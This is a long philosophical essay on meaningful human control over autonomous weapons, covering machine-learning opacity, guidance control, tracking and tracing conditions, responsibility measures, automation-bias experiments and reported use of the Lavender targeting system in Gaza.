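The ICRC says that air-defence systems that count as autonomous weapons generally run on simple, rule-based software, but it is concerned about an apparent trend towards more complex AI. An engineer can read a rule such as "fire if an object approaches above this speed and below this height", but can inspect every number in a large neural network and still be unable to say why it flagged a particular vehicle.

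Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, examines a similar problem in science. Ratti uses "epistemic control" more broadly. Scientists have more of it when a scientific tool conforms better to their standards and when they can better trace how it works. Two kinds of error show how they can lose it. In a "shortcut", a network gets good results from something irrelevant. For instance, it might sort medical scans into cancerous and healthy based on non-medical information that someone accidentally left in the image. In an "adversarial attack", someone changes the data, perhaps only a few pixels, in a way that people can't see but that makes the network perform worse. Scientists find both hard to anticipate because they often cannot put what the network relies on into human concepts.

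A weapon's recogniser could have the same faults. If most of the tanks in its training photographs stood in mud, it might misclassify other vehicles in mud as tanks, and test photographs from the same training ground would not reveal the problem.

Ratti argues that scientists who use opaque machine learning systems can still control other important parts of the scientific process. This is a reply to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who had argued that machine learning may push humans out of the centre of science. Militaries can likewise keep some control by choosing the training data, the tests and the places where they use the weapon. But the comparison is limited, because a scientist can check a surprising result before publishing it, while a commander can't take back a strike.

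Opacity alone doesn't make test results worthless. If engineers freeze a network before launch, the network that flies is the one they tested. If it keeps learning after launch, the test results may no longer apply. Suppose the recogniser adjusts itself over the valley and its false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 5%. It will then flag about 50 civilian vehicles instead of 20, and the share of flagged vehicles that are tanks will fall from 32% to 16%. Without a radio link, the commander would have no sign of the change. Even with one, the data the munition sent back might not reveal it (engineers discuss this problem as one of observability).

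The ICRC treats machine learning that changes how a weapon functions after activation as a leading example of opacity. It argues that when users cannot understand, predict or explain a system's output, they lack control over its effects, and the weapon may then be indiscriminate by nature. It wants a new treaty to ban weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain.

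The diplomats' December 2025 draft was narrower. Under it, states would ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. This may miss the drifting recogniser, which could come to flag more and more harvesters while the search area, the time limit and the instruction to attack tanks all stayed the same. Some learning after launch, such as updating a map of where the munition has already searched or learning to correct for a crosswind, is harmless because it does not change what the munition treats as a target. A rule meant to protect the user's knowledge would do better to cover any learning that could change what the weapon strikes.

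### Whether a good test record can replace insight

One reply to worries about opacity is that people often rely on things they don't understand. A deminer can trust a dog to smell explosives without knowing how a dog's nose works, because the dog has found mines in many trials. Reliabilism, one of the theories of knowledge that Devitt considers for weapons, supports this reply. On that view, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, even if the believer doesn't understand the process.

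The reply is fairly strong. The corroded landmine shows that insight is of little use without reliability, and civilians would probably be safer near an opaque recogniser that makes few mistakes than near a simple one that makes many. But a test record only describes performance under test conditions, and a dog trained in dry fields may do worse in wet ones.

The user therefore has to judge whether today's scene is similar enough to the tests, which requires knowing what the recogniser responds to but not understanding the whole network. If it relies on engine heat, the commander should worry about other vehicles with hot engines. If it relies on shape, the commander should worry more about snow and camouflage nets. Someone who has only the test score can't tell which differences between the test range and the valley matter.

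More varied testing would reduce the problem, and the July 2026 draft called for tests in realistic and variable environments. But establishing a very low error rate takes many trials. If a recogniser makes no errors in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it flags fewer than one civilian vehicle in 5,000, the rate needed in the valley, they would have to try it on about 15,000 civilian vehicles with no false alarms. Even that result would hold only for vehicles, weather and terrain like those in the tests, and an enemy could still invent a decoy the testers had not thought of.

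Designers could also make the weapon hold back when conditions differ from those it was tested in. Devitt describes a drone that normally identifies targets with its own vision software, a human operator and outside intelligence. Devitt suggests that if the drone loses communications and has only its own systems left, it may have to withdraw from the mission. A lost radio link is easy to detect, but detecting that a harvest has changed the scene in a way that matters is much harder, because it requires another recogniser with its own test record and errors.

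On the open sea, little except a missile flies fast and low towards a ship, so a good test record may be nearly all the crew of the ship's gun needs. In the valley at harvest time, the commander also needs someone who can say what besides a tank would match the munition's target profile.

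## Normative control and what it means for a weapon to answer to reasons

Suppose the commander in the valley finds out exactly what the munition will do. It never mistakes a harvester for a tank, and it attacks every tank it finds, including one whose crew has climbed out with their hands up. The commander has causal control over the launch and excellent epistemic control over what follows. But the crew's surrender, a very strong reason to hold fire, has no effect on the attack, so the commander lacks the normative control that a rifleman in the same field would have. The best-known account of this difference comes from the philosophy of free will.

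### Guidance control in a person

In their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that the kind of control that makes a person responsible for an action is "guidance control". According to Fischer's summary in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* (2006), a person has guidance control of an action if the action comes from a mechanism that is the person's own and is moderately responsive to reasons.

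The "mechanism" is whatever in the person actually produces the action, such as deliberation or habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on compatibilism uses an example to explain why the theory is about the mechanism and not the whole person. Frank Zappa plays the banjo because he wants to, while a demon stands by to make him play if he wavers. Zappa cannot stop, whatever reason comes up. But the demon never intervenes, and without the demon, the mechanism that produces his playing would respond to a good reason to stop.

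Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out what "moderately responsive" means. The mechanism must meet two conditions:

1. It is regularly receptive to reasons, some of them moral. In a range of possible situations where there is sufficient reason to act differently, the person recognises that reason, and these situations form an understandable pattern.
2. It is at least weakly reactive to reasons. In at least one possible situation, the person recognises such a reason and acts differently because of it.

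Their example is someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. A buyer who would have seen a price of $5 million as a reason not to buy is receptive to at least one reason. But if the same buyer would not have seen $6 million as too much, this pattern of responses makes no sense, and the first condition fails.

The second condition requires only one situation because Fischer and Ravizza think that a mechanism that can act on one reason to do otherwise can act on any. Todd and Tognazzini note that many commentators have criticised this claim, and that Fischer has since argued that the theory can work without it.

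A mechanism becomes a person's own when they "take responsibility" for it. They come to see that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for this, and they believe these things on good evidence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. They know the coin is random, so they can't blame it for the result. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons well enough, but through a mechanism that someone else put there.

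Todd and Tognazzini raise an objection to the theory that matters for weapons. They imagine Tony, who can recognise everyone's pain except yours as a reason not to slap them. He slaps you. Tony's mechanism is receptive to reasons in many other situations, so he seems to have guidance control, but he could not recognise the only reason that mattered here. One repair they consider is to require that a person be able to recognise the reason actually present.

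A weapon could easily be like Tony. A drone might hold fire for hospitals, ambulances, school buses and harvesters but be unable to recognise a surrender. Despite its general restraint, it could still attack a tank crew with their hands up. The idea that one reaction is enough also looks less plausible for machines than for people. Software that breaks off an attack when it detects a red cross may do nothing when it detects a white flag, since engineers may have to provide for each response separately.

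### From a mind to a system of people and machines

Fischer and Ravizza wrote about individual human minds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend their theory using the view, influential in cognitive science, that human decisions depend partly on things outside the brain. If a weapon is part of the mechanism through which people act, the two parts of guidance control can apply to the whole arrangement of people, software and hardware. Responsiveness to reasons becomes a "tracking" condition, and ownership becomes a "tracing" condition.

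The tracking condition requires a decision-making system to be demonstrably and verifiably "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", no matter how many models, devices or layers of software lie between a person and the final effect.

The tracing condition holds that what the system does must be traceable to a proper moral understanding on the part of at least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, both:

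- what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world;
- that other people may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and their own role.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present each condition as necessary. The words "relevant in the circumstances" rule out a weapon like Tony, the drone that cannot recognise surrender, because it fails the condition whenever surrender is the relevant reason. "Demonstrably and verifiably" adds an epistemic requirement, so a weapon that happened to respond to all the right reasons would still fail if nobody could show that it did.

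Tracing requires one person to have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that only the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do. Nobody has both kinds of understanding, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control even though everyone means well. This requirement is stricter than letting the engineer and the commander pool what they know about harvesters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven impose it mainly because someone who sees both the danger and their own part in it is able and motivated to prevent harm, and only secondarily because it helps to identify someone to blame afterwards.

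They doubt that commanders can meet the condition at present. Before a launch, a general would have to judge, among other things, how well the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether anyone could switch it off in time. Requiring commanders to make these judgments does not give them the ability to do so.

### Following the facts and the reasons they give

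A weapon that tracks reasons must register the relevant facts and change its behaviour in the way those facts require. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this "dual tracking". In their example, a system should represent children at a target as children. If the people there turned out to be young men carrying explosives, who might be legitimate targets, the system should register that and change its behaviour to match the new reasons.

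The munition in the valley could fail at either job. Suppose its makers add a camera that reliably detects people leaving a tank with raised hands, but the software has no rule to break off the attack when this happens. The munition would detect the surrender and strike anyway, and fixing it would require a new rule. Or suppose the software has a rule to spare crews who surrender, but the munition has only its radar, microphone and vibration sensor, none of which can detect a gesture. It would still kill the crew, but fixing it would require a new sensor.

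A weapon's sensors cannot detect some of the relevant facts. If a ceasefire begins at noon, a tank stops being a legitimate target, but no sensor pointed at it will show the change. Someone has to send that information to the munition, which is impossible without a radio link.

### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition requires the reasons to be human, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open whose reasons they must be. A weapon can be under meaningful human control without always following its operator's reasons, provided that it sufficiently follows those of other people, such as designers, commanders or legislators. On their view, a self-driving car should follow a public authority's traffic rules, not a particular driver's eccentric interpretation of them.

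Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, arrange reasons on a scale. In one example, a car turns right because the driver wanted to steer right, in order to leave the motorway, in order to get home, in order to go to bed early and do well at work the next day. All of these reasons explain the turn. "Proximal" reasons, like the intention to steer right, are simple and close to the behaviour. "Distal" reasons, like the plan to get home safely, are more complex and further away, usually in time. At the far end are norms and laws, which belong less to the driver than to governments and societies.

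The table applies the scale to the valley, with invented reasons.

| | In the car | In the valley | Usually whose reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate intention | Steer right now | Hit this vehicle now | Driver; operator |
| Plan | Get home safely | Stop the tanks without harming the farmers | Driver; commander |
| Norm | Obey traffic law | Spare people who surrender | Lawmakers, society |

A machine can respond to a person's immediate intentions (proximal reasons) while failing to serve their broader goals (distal reasons). In 2016, a Tesla Model S in "autopilot" mode failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road and crashed into it, killing the driver. The company said that the driver had not been monitoring the car properly, despite several warnings. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that the car was responsive to the driver's immediate intentions, since it would have stopped if the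 driver had braked in time. But the driver also wanted to arrive safely. The car failed to serve that goal because it did not detect the lorry and had no means of noticing that the driver was unready to take over and stopping at the roadside. They conclude that more automation can increase human control if it makes the system respond better to what people want overall.

This usefully corrects the idea that direct operation is what matters. Most people on a train intend to arrive but have no intentions about its braking. Similarly, nobody in the valley intends to hit a particular vehicle, because the munition selects the vehicles itself. If the munition is under normative control, it must be through the plan and the norm.

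But reasons can conflict, and then someone has to decide which ones the machine should follow. As an illustration, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose that a car should follow the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. They imagine John, who passes a wrecked car late at night and wants to drive on. Because the duty to rescue overrides his plan to go home, his car disconnects the pedals and steering wheel, pulls over, calls the emergency services and tells him to go and help. They do not advocate such cars, and say that the choice of which reasons to follow is a normative one on which reasonable people may disagree.

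A weapon on John's model might refuse to fire at a hospital whatever its operator ordered. Many people would welcome that, though it would put the weapon under the control of whoever wrote its rules instead of anyone on the battlefield. The same ordering of reasons could also make a weapon overrule an operator who sees children near a tank and tries to abort the attack. The intention to abort is proximal and conflicts with the commander's more distal plan to stop the tanks, so a weapon that recognised only those two reasons would continue the attack. The law that protects the children is more distal still and should take priority, but it can do so only if some part of the system recognises that it applies, and in this case only the operator does.

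### Reasons people act on and reasons they have

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio mostly describe reasons as intentions and plans, and people can have terrible intentions or base their plans on mistakes. Philosophers therefore distinguish two kinds of reason. A motivating reason is a consideration that someone acts on. A normative reason counts for or against the action, whether or not anyone is aware of it. Suppose a commander orders a strike on a barn in the belief that it holds ammunition. That belief and the wish to destroy the ammunition supply the motivating reason. In fact, a family is sheltering in the barn, which is a normative reason not to strike. A weapon that followed only the commander's motivating reasons would bomb the barn.

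Veluwenkamp argues that meaningful control requires a system to follow normative reasons. The tracking condition gets much of its appeal from theories like Fischer and Ravizza's, which are supposed to explain, for example, why a severe addict is not in control. But an addict's behaviour follows the addict's motivating reasons very closely. The addict craves the drug, believes it will satisfy the craving, and takes it. If following motivating reasons were enough for control, addicts would be in control of their drug use. The addict lacks the ability to act on the good reasons for stopping. So if the tracking condition is to have the same appeal for weapons as it has for people, it must require weapons to respond to good reasons too.

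In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) accept this conclusion and add that the distinction is independent of the one between proximal and distal reasons. An intention to fire now and a plan for the whole war can both rest on mistakes.

However, Veluwenkamp recognises a difficulty with this conclusion. Some moral theories, including many forms of consequentialism, hold that normative reasons are "agent-neutral", so that a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. If killing the family in the barn would make the world worse, the commander, the programmer, the operator and the enemy all have the same reason to prevent it. Because they share the reason that a weapon would follow in sparing the barn, tracking can't settle whose control the weapon is under or who is responsible for it. In the extreme case, a drone that ignored every order and always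 did what there was most reason to do would follow normative reasons perfectly, but it would be odd to describe it as under anyone's control.

Baum and colleagues answer by tying a person's reasons to her roles. They write about AI agents in general, and their main example is a researcher who lets an AI system handle her correspondence. She has reasons to keep certain manuscripts confidential because she is a member of her institution, and reasons to make time for students because she supervises them. Even if such a reason ultimately rests on something that matters to everyone, her role is what brings it into her instructions to the system. The system therefore follows *her* reasons, and she is answerable for what it does. They concede that this limits the theory to cases where someone has such a role.

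The reply suits armies better than most organisations, since military roles are formal and the law attaches duties to them. But a role doesn't always identify one person. A planner and a commander may share the duty to verify the same target, so a weapon that reflected this duty would be following the reasons of both. The reply also works less well for the most basic reasons. The commander's role explains why checking the barn is this officer's job, but the reason not to kill the family would be just as strong if nobody had that job.

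Veluwenkamp prefers to let tracing alone determine who is responsible. Tracking would then require only that the system respond to the right facts and reasons, no matter whose reasons they are. This solution seems cleaner. It also explains what is missing in the case of the drone that ignores all orders, which fails the tracing condition if nobody both understands it and accepts that its actions will be attributed to them.

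### Control in the service of bad ends

In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, meaningful human control does not guarantee good behaviour. They describe a commander who knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it in an unlawful attack anyway, to gain a military advantage. The weapon does what the commander wanted. They argue that this case satisfies the tracing condition, and that it also satisfies the tracking condition because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons, even though they are the wrong reasons.

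The verdict sounds right, since a deliberate war crime is very different from a loss of control. But it is hard to reconcile with Veluwenkamp's argument, because the attack went ahead despite overwhelming normative reason against it. If control required a system always to do what the good reasons favour, nobody could commit a war crime with a weapon under their control, which is absurd.

Fischer and Ravizza's theory suggests a way to reconcile the two. Guidance control requires an ability to respond to good reasons, and people can have that ability without using it. The commander could see that the attack was wrong and could have called it off for that reason. The system that included the commander could therefore respond to normative reasons until launch, but the commander chose to ignore them. An addict, or a munition that cannot recognise surrender, doesn't have that choice.

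### The thermostat objection

Wood thinks that the tracking condition asks for the wrong thing altogether. The objection in Wood (2026) begins with an office thermostat set to 72°F, which turns the heating and the air conditioning on and off by itself. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. If meaningful control requires tracking, a person has meaningful control over a device only if the device tracks the relevant moral reasons.
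2. A thermostat tracks no moral reasons.
3. The person who sets a thermostat has meaningful control over it.
4. Therefore, meaningful control does not require tracking.

To show that moral reasons can be at stake even with a thermostat, Wood imagines that a colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting and may fall ill if the room is cold. This is a moral reason to turn up the heat, but the thermostat does not respond to it.

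To answer the objection that a thermostat is too simple to compare with an autonomous weapon, Wood describes a "smart" one that senses how warm its owner feels and uses machine learning to get better at this. On the day of the visit the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, which is bad for the colleague. Suppose also that the owner can change the settings only early in the morning. Wood maintains that the thermostat is still under the owner's control and that the owner has simply failed in a duty to the colleague, perhaps through forgetfulness.

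A second argument concerns the law. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven object that autonomous weapons cannot track the reasoning that international law requires. Wood replies that no rule of international law requires a weapon to track reasons or change its behaviour in response to new moral information. Under the law, weapons aren't expected to make decisions, and in Wood's view they can't make any and instead execute processes that people have set up.

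Wood also considers someone who fires a gun blindly into the air. The shooter doesn't control where the bullets land, but does control the gun, and is using it with gross negligence. Wood argues that anyone who denies that the shooter controls the gun would have to say that a gust of wind can deprive a soldier of meaningful control.

Wood does not think that launching a weapon is enough for control. Users must be competent, which means knowing a system well enough to foresee reasonably what it will do and to set suitable limits on it. Wood also excludes weapons that go on learning in the field. (The limits that people can set before launch are the core of Wood's positive account.)

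### Whether the user can do the tracking

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had already answered a related worry, that machines may not be intelligent enough to recognise reasons. They call this a common misunderstanding of tracking, because the condition applies to the whole system, including the people in it, who may be what makes it responsive. Their answer also applies to Wood. The thermostat alone tracks no moral reasons, but a system that also includes an owner who would turn it up for a sick visitor does. On this reading, the tracking condition does not imply the first premise, because it does not require the device itself to track anything.

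This resolves the simple thermostat case, as long as the owner is in the room and can reach the dial. It also greatly weakens the point about law. Wood is right, and Article 36 agrees, that legal obligations fall on people. But one of those obligations is to call off an attack in certain circumstances, and people can do that only if some part of the system can still respond when those circumstances arise.

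The smart thermostat that the owner can set only in the morning is a harder case. Wood's verdict is plausible there because the visit was already scheduled. The owner could have taken the colleague into account but forgot, much as the commander in the unlawful attack could have done the right thing but didn't. But suppose the colleague decides to visit only at noon, so that the owner had nothing to remember that morning. The owner still controls the thermostat in that they chose its settings, but no part of the system, human or mechanical, can respond to the colleague's arrival, so the room is not under the relevant kind of control if what matters is the colleague's health.

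A tank crew may surrender fifty minutes after launch, which creates a new reason not to attack them. Even a commander who is conscientious, competent and fully informed about the munition cannot respond at launch to a surrender that has not happened yet. The wind is a poor comparison, because it changes where a bullet goes without giving anyone a new reason to hold fire. New reasons can also arise while a bullet is in the air, as Wood notes elsewhere in the paper, but a bullet's flight usually leaves very little time for one, whereas the munition searches for an hour.

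Including the user therefore makes the tracking condition workable, but it doesn't guarantee that every weapon with a good user meets it. Whether a weapon meets it depends on which reasons could arise at each stage and what could respond to them. The commander can respond before launch, but after launch only the munition can if there is no radio link. If the munition can't, the remaining option is to use it where no new reason is likely to arise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for this, suggesting that a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might be under meaningful control on a road that keeps cyclists out. Wood's view and theirs would probably lead to the same conclusion about a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles over open water. They lead to different conclusions about the valley, where the farmers can come out to work and the tank crews can surrender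 at any time during the hour.

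## Pressing a button without understanding or judgement

One way to handle surrenders in the valley would be to give the munition a radio link and have someone approve each strike. That person could respond to a crew that gave up fifty minutes after launch, but only if they could see the surrender and acted on it. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) describe a person with little more than a fire button, who sits in a room and must press it every time a light bulb comes on, firing a weapon with each press. Horowitz and Scharre conclude that a human has fired the weapon but that human control over it is "far from meaningful".

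### What the press settles

The person in the room still has causal control over the firing. As long as their button works and nobody else has one, the weapon fires if and only if they press the button, so they pass Himmelreich's test. They don't control what the weapon hits, which depends on whatever aims it.

The person pressing the button has almost no epistemic control. They may know that pressing it will fire a shot, but not where the shot will land or who is there. Horowitz and Scharre think the problem is that the person acts without information about the situation or the consequences.

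Normative control is missing too. If the light comes on for a tank, then for a tank whose crew has surrendered, and then for an ambulance, the person presses the button all three times. Nothing about the target would change what the person does, partly because they can't see it and partly because they treat the light as reason enough to press. Fixing one of these problems would not fix the other. With a video screen, the person would know more but might keep pressing out of habit. A conscientious person without a screen would want to spare the surrendering crew but wouldn't know that they had surrendered.

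Under Article 36's premise about fire buttons, pressing a button in this way does not count as control. The United States' working paper *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), however, separates judgement from control. In its terms, someone who approves strikes by reflex may have control but exercises "little, if any, judgment".

The disagreement is mostly about what "control" means. The American paper uses the word for the handling of the weapon, while Horowitz and Scharre also require an informed decision. The definition matters in a treaty, because a rule that required only control in the American sense would permit a person to fire a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on.

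The American paper also argues that automation can improve judgement, because an operator with fewer basic tasks has more time to understand the wider situation. That is plausible, but it depends on how the operator uses the time. A headquarters could use the extra time to examine each target more carefully or to approve more targets per hour.

### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much the person at the button contributes. By "responsibility" they mean causal responsibility, the human's share in determining what the whole system does. Let Y be the machine's recommendation and Z the outcome, which is either an attack or no attack. The human share is:

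Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H is Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, which equals −Σ *p* log₂ *p* over the possible outcomes. It is 0 bits if the outcome is certain and 1 bit if an attack is exactly as likely as not. H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the recommendation is known. The model attributes all of this uncertainty to the human. The share is therefore 0 if the recommendation determines the outcome, and 1 if it gives no information about it.

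Suppose a machine recommends attacking half of the objects it finds and sparing the other half, and an operator makes the final decision. An operator who always follows the recommendation scores 0. If the operator goes against it in a random 5% of cases, the remaining uncertainty is −(0.95 log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05), or about 0.29 bits. Half of the objects are still attacked on average, so H(Z) is 1 bit and the score is 0.29. An operator who ignores the machine and flips a coin scores 1.

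| What the operator does | Uncertainty left once the recommendation is known | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the recommendation | 0 bits | 0 |
| Always does the opposite | 0 bits | 0 |
| Departs at random in 5% of cases | 0.29 bits | 0.29 |
| Departs in exactly the 5% of cases where the machine is wrong | 0.29 bits | 0.29 |
| Flips a coin | 1 bit | 1 |

The coin-flipper gets the highest possible score without exercising any judgement. The third and fourth operators also get the same score as each other, though they behave very differently. Suppose the machine makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong, half of them to attack and half not to. The random operator will reverse about 50 recommendations, only two or three of them wrong. The careful operator will reverse all 50 wrong ones and nothing else. Their scores match because the measure records how often an operator departs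 from the machine's advice but not whether the operator is right to do so.

The score also differs from causal control as Himmelreich defines it. If we treat the light bulb as the machine's recommendation, the person in the room scores 0, although no shot could happen without their press. Himmelreich considers what would happen if the person did not press. Douer and Meyer measure how much of the actual variation in outcomes comes from the person, which is none if the person presses every time.

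Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and an operator who also observes the objects and makes the final decision. They assume that the operator is perfectly rational, knows how good the machine is and combines both sources of information optimally. The human share falls below 20% if the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, and is close to zero if it is more than three times as good. If they are equally good, the share is about 40–60% when both are highly capable and 60–80% when both are poor, because the operator has little reason to change their mind based on a poor machine's classification.

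These results support Douer and Meyer's warning that a rule can put a human in the loop without giving them much influence. In their model, it makes no difference whether the operator must authorise an attack or can only cancel it, because the decision and the information are the same in both cases. However, the model leaves out how long the operator has to decide.

But a low share doesn't show that the operator has stopped thinking. The operators in this model weigh all the evidence correctly and sensibly follow a much better machine, yet they would score about the same as someone who approved everything by reflex. To find out whether real people defer for good reasons, researchers have to look at when those people defer.

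### How people respond to a machine's advice

The main experiments use simulated advice and simple tasks. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies, with 135 and 423 participants, who acted as drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight grey images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol on each image marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, though they didn't know this. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

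When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58% of the time in the first study and 67% in the second. Their accuracy in those rounds fell from 72% to 54% in the first study and from 65% to 41% in the second. The robot had told them it could make mistakes. People also reversed their answer 65% of the time when the machine didn't seem human and only displayed its verdict in a text box.

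Still, these participants weren't pressing by reflex. Those who reversed their first answer had been less confident in it than those who kept it, and people were more reluctant to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round. Deferring when unsure is reasonable if the adviser is good, but they had no evidence that this one was, and without feedback on their answers they couldn't find out. Holbrook and colleagues also say that the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures.

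In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems, using a task in which people could often check the advice they received. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had a few seconds to judge from features such as wing shape whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from what they were told was an AI or a human analyst. Across all conditions, they changed their answer 23% of the time. Those with moderate knowledge and experience of AI switched most often after AI advice, which suggests that a little familiarity may increase reliance.

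Soldiers might follow wrong AI advice less often than civilians. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same task in the earlier survey. It used the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. After adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI, it estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. This made almost no difference in the comparison group.

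That last result is the most encouraging, because the cadets' trust depended on a good reason for it. But the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter much, but chatbots became common in between, so the gap between the public and the cadets may not be due to military training. The cadets also weren't tired, frightened or responsible for anyone's life.

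Advice can change people's values as well as their reading of the facts. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work with either a robot or a human adviser for three months. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. After their adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. When the adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths, 28 of those 30 changed it again. Robots and humans had about the same influence, so people may be susceptible to advice in general. No group answered again without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway.

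A system can also leave its overseer with little to decide. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 participants watched videos of a delivery drone in ten critical situations. The screen always listed six possible actions, but a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the participant's group. Participants could also reject them all. In the last situation, every action led to a crash.

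Participants with only one available action felt less responsible afterwards than the others, and felt that they had caused less and known less. They performed better, however, because the AI had left them only the correct action in the first nine rounds. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt.

The participants weren't controlling a weapon. The study also suggests that an operator could still feel responsible without being in control, if a designer added a second option that no sensible person would choose. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". For an operator who can only approve or reject a strike, rejection has to be a real option, which it isn't if the operator lacks the information to justify it.

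### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

The best-known reports of reflexive approval in war concern Lavender, an AI system the Israeli military used in Gaza to mark suspected militants. People approved the targets and carried out the strikes, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon. In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that it had marked tens of thousands of people. According to the passage quoted by Longreads (2024), early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check the underlying intelligence. One source, who said people were often only a "rubber stamp", reported usually spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was male.

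The military disputed this account, saying that the data were only advisory and that humans still made the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). In a statement quoted by The Conversation, it said that analysts must conduct "independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the legal definitions.

These accounts are partly compatible, since the military described what analysts were required to do and the source described what they did in practice. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reaches the same conclusion, and argues that the important issue is whether anyone properly vets a target between the machine's initial screening and the strike.

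Kahn and colleagues go further in a footnote. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they write that the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence commanders had accepted. But the source quoted by +972 described how long they chose to spend, not how long they were given. It is also possible that officers approved names quickly because commanders had accepted a certain level of confidence.

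If the source's description is accurate, the check was only slightly better than pressing a button when a light comes on, because the only finding that could change the decision was that the target was a woman. According to the Inquirer, the +972 report put Lavender's error rate at 10%. If the system wrongly marked 100 people out of 1,000, checking their sex would catch the women among those 100 but none of the male civilians.

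The 20 seconds matter less than what happened before them. They might be enough to confirm the work of an analyst who had spent a day on the case, but not to do that work. If commanders knowingly accepted the error rate, the quick approvals were not simply automation bias, because someone had exercised judgement about the policy, though perhaps nobody had done so about the particular man.

### Soldiers who fire on someone else's word

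Soldiers have often fired without knowing much about what they would hit. Horowitz and Scharre point out that a fighter pilot attacking an aircraft beyond visual range depends entirely on sensors and computers. A pilot bombing a pre-planned target may have had no part in choosing it. Few people would say these pilots lack control over their weapons, so perhaps ignorance isn't the problem in the room with the light bulb.

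Horowitz and Scharre use such cases to argue against definitions of control that demand too much knowledge, such as Sharkey's requirement of "full" awareness. They still think the person in the room lacks meaningful control. A pilot combines the sensor readings with what they know about the weapon, the likely targets and the wider situation, and judges whether the attack is lawful, rather than firing merely because a light has come on. Pilots can also rely on other people's decisions. Each person is responsible for their own part, and relying on others "does not mean blind trust".

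On this view, much depends on who or what turns on the light. Suppose a spotter watches the target and turns on the light only after seeing an enemy tank whose crew is still fighting. The person at the button knows as little as before, but the case now resembles artillery, where a gun crew fires at coordinates from an observer. If the tank crew surrendered, the spotter would leave the light off. The spotter understands the target and responds to the reasons for and against the attack, although someone else presses the button.

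If software turns on the light instead, there may be nobody in that position. People have chosen and tested the software, but none of them has considered this tank. Adding someone to press the button changes this only if that person takes over some of the spotter's work.

So the objection refutes the idea that everyone who fires a weapon must understand the whole attack, but an attack that nobody understands may still lack adequate control. Horowitz and Scharre also argue, partly on practical grounds, that states are unlikely to adopt a definition that rules out weapons they already use without controversy. This is a good reason for diplomats to be modest, but states can be wrong about how much control their soldiers have had.

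### Interfaces that make the user think

Some researchers hope to prevent reflexive approval by redesigning the screen to include "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people reason before they act. Holbrook and colleagues mention two examples: requiring time to deliberate before the AI's advice appears, and showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which such features reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals, not using weapons.

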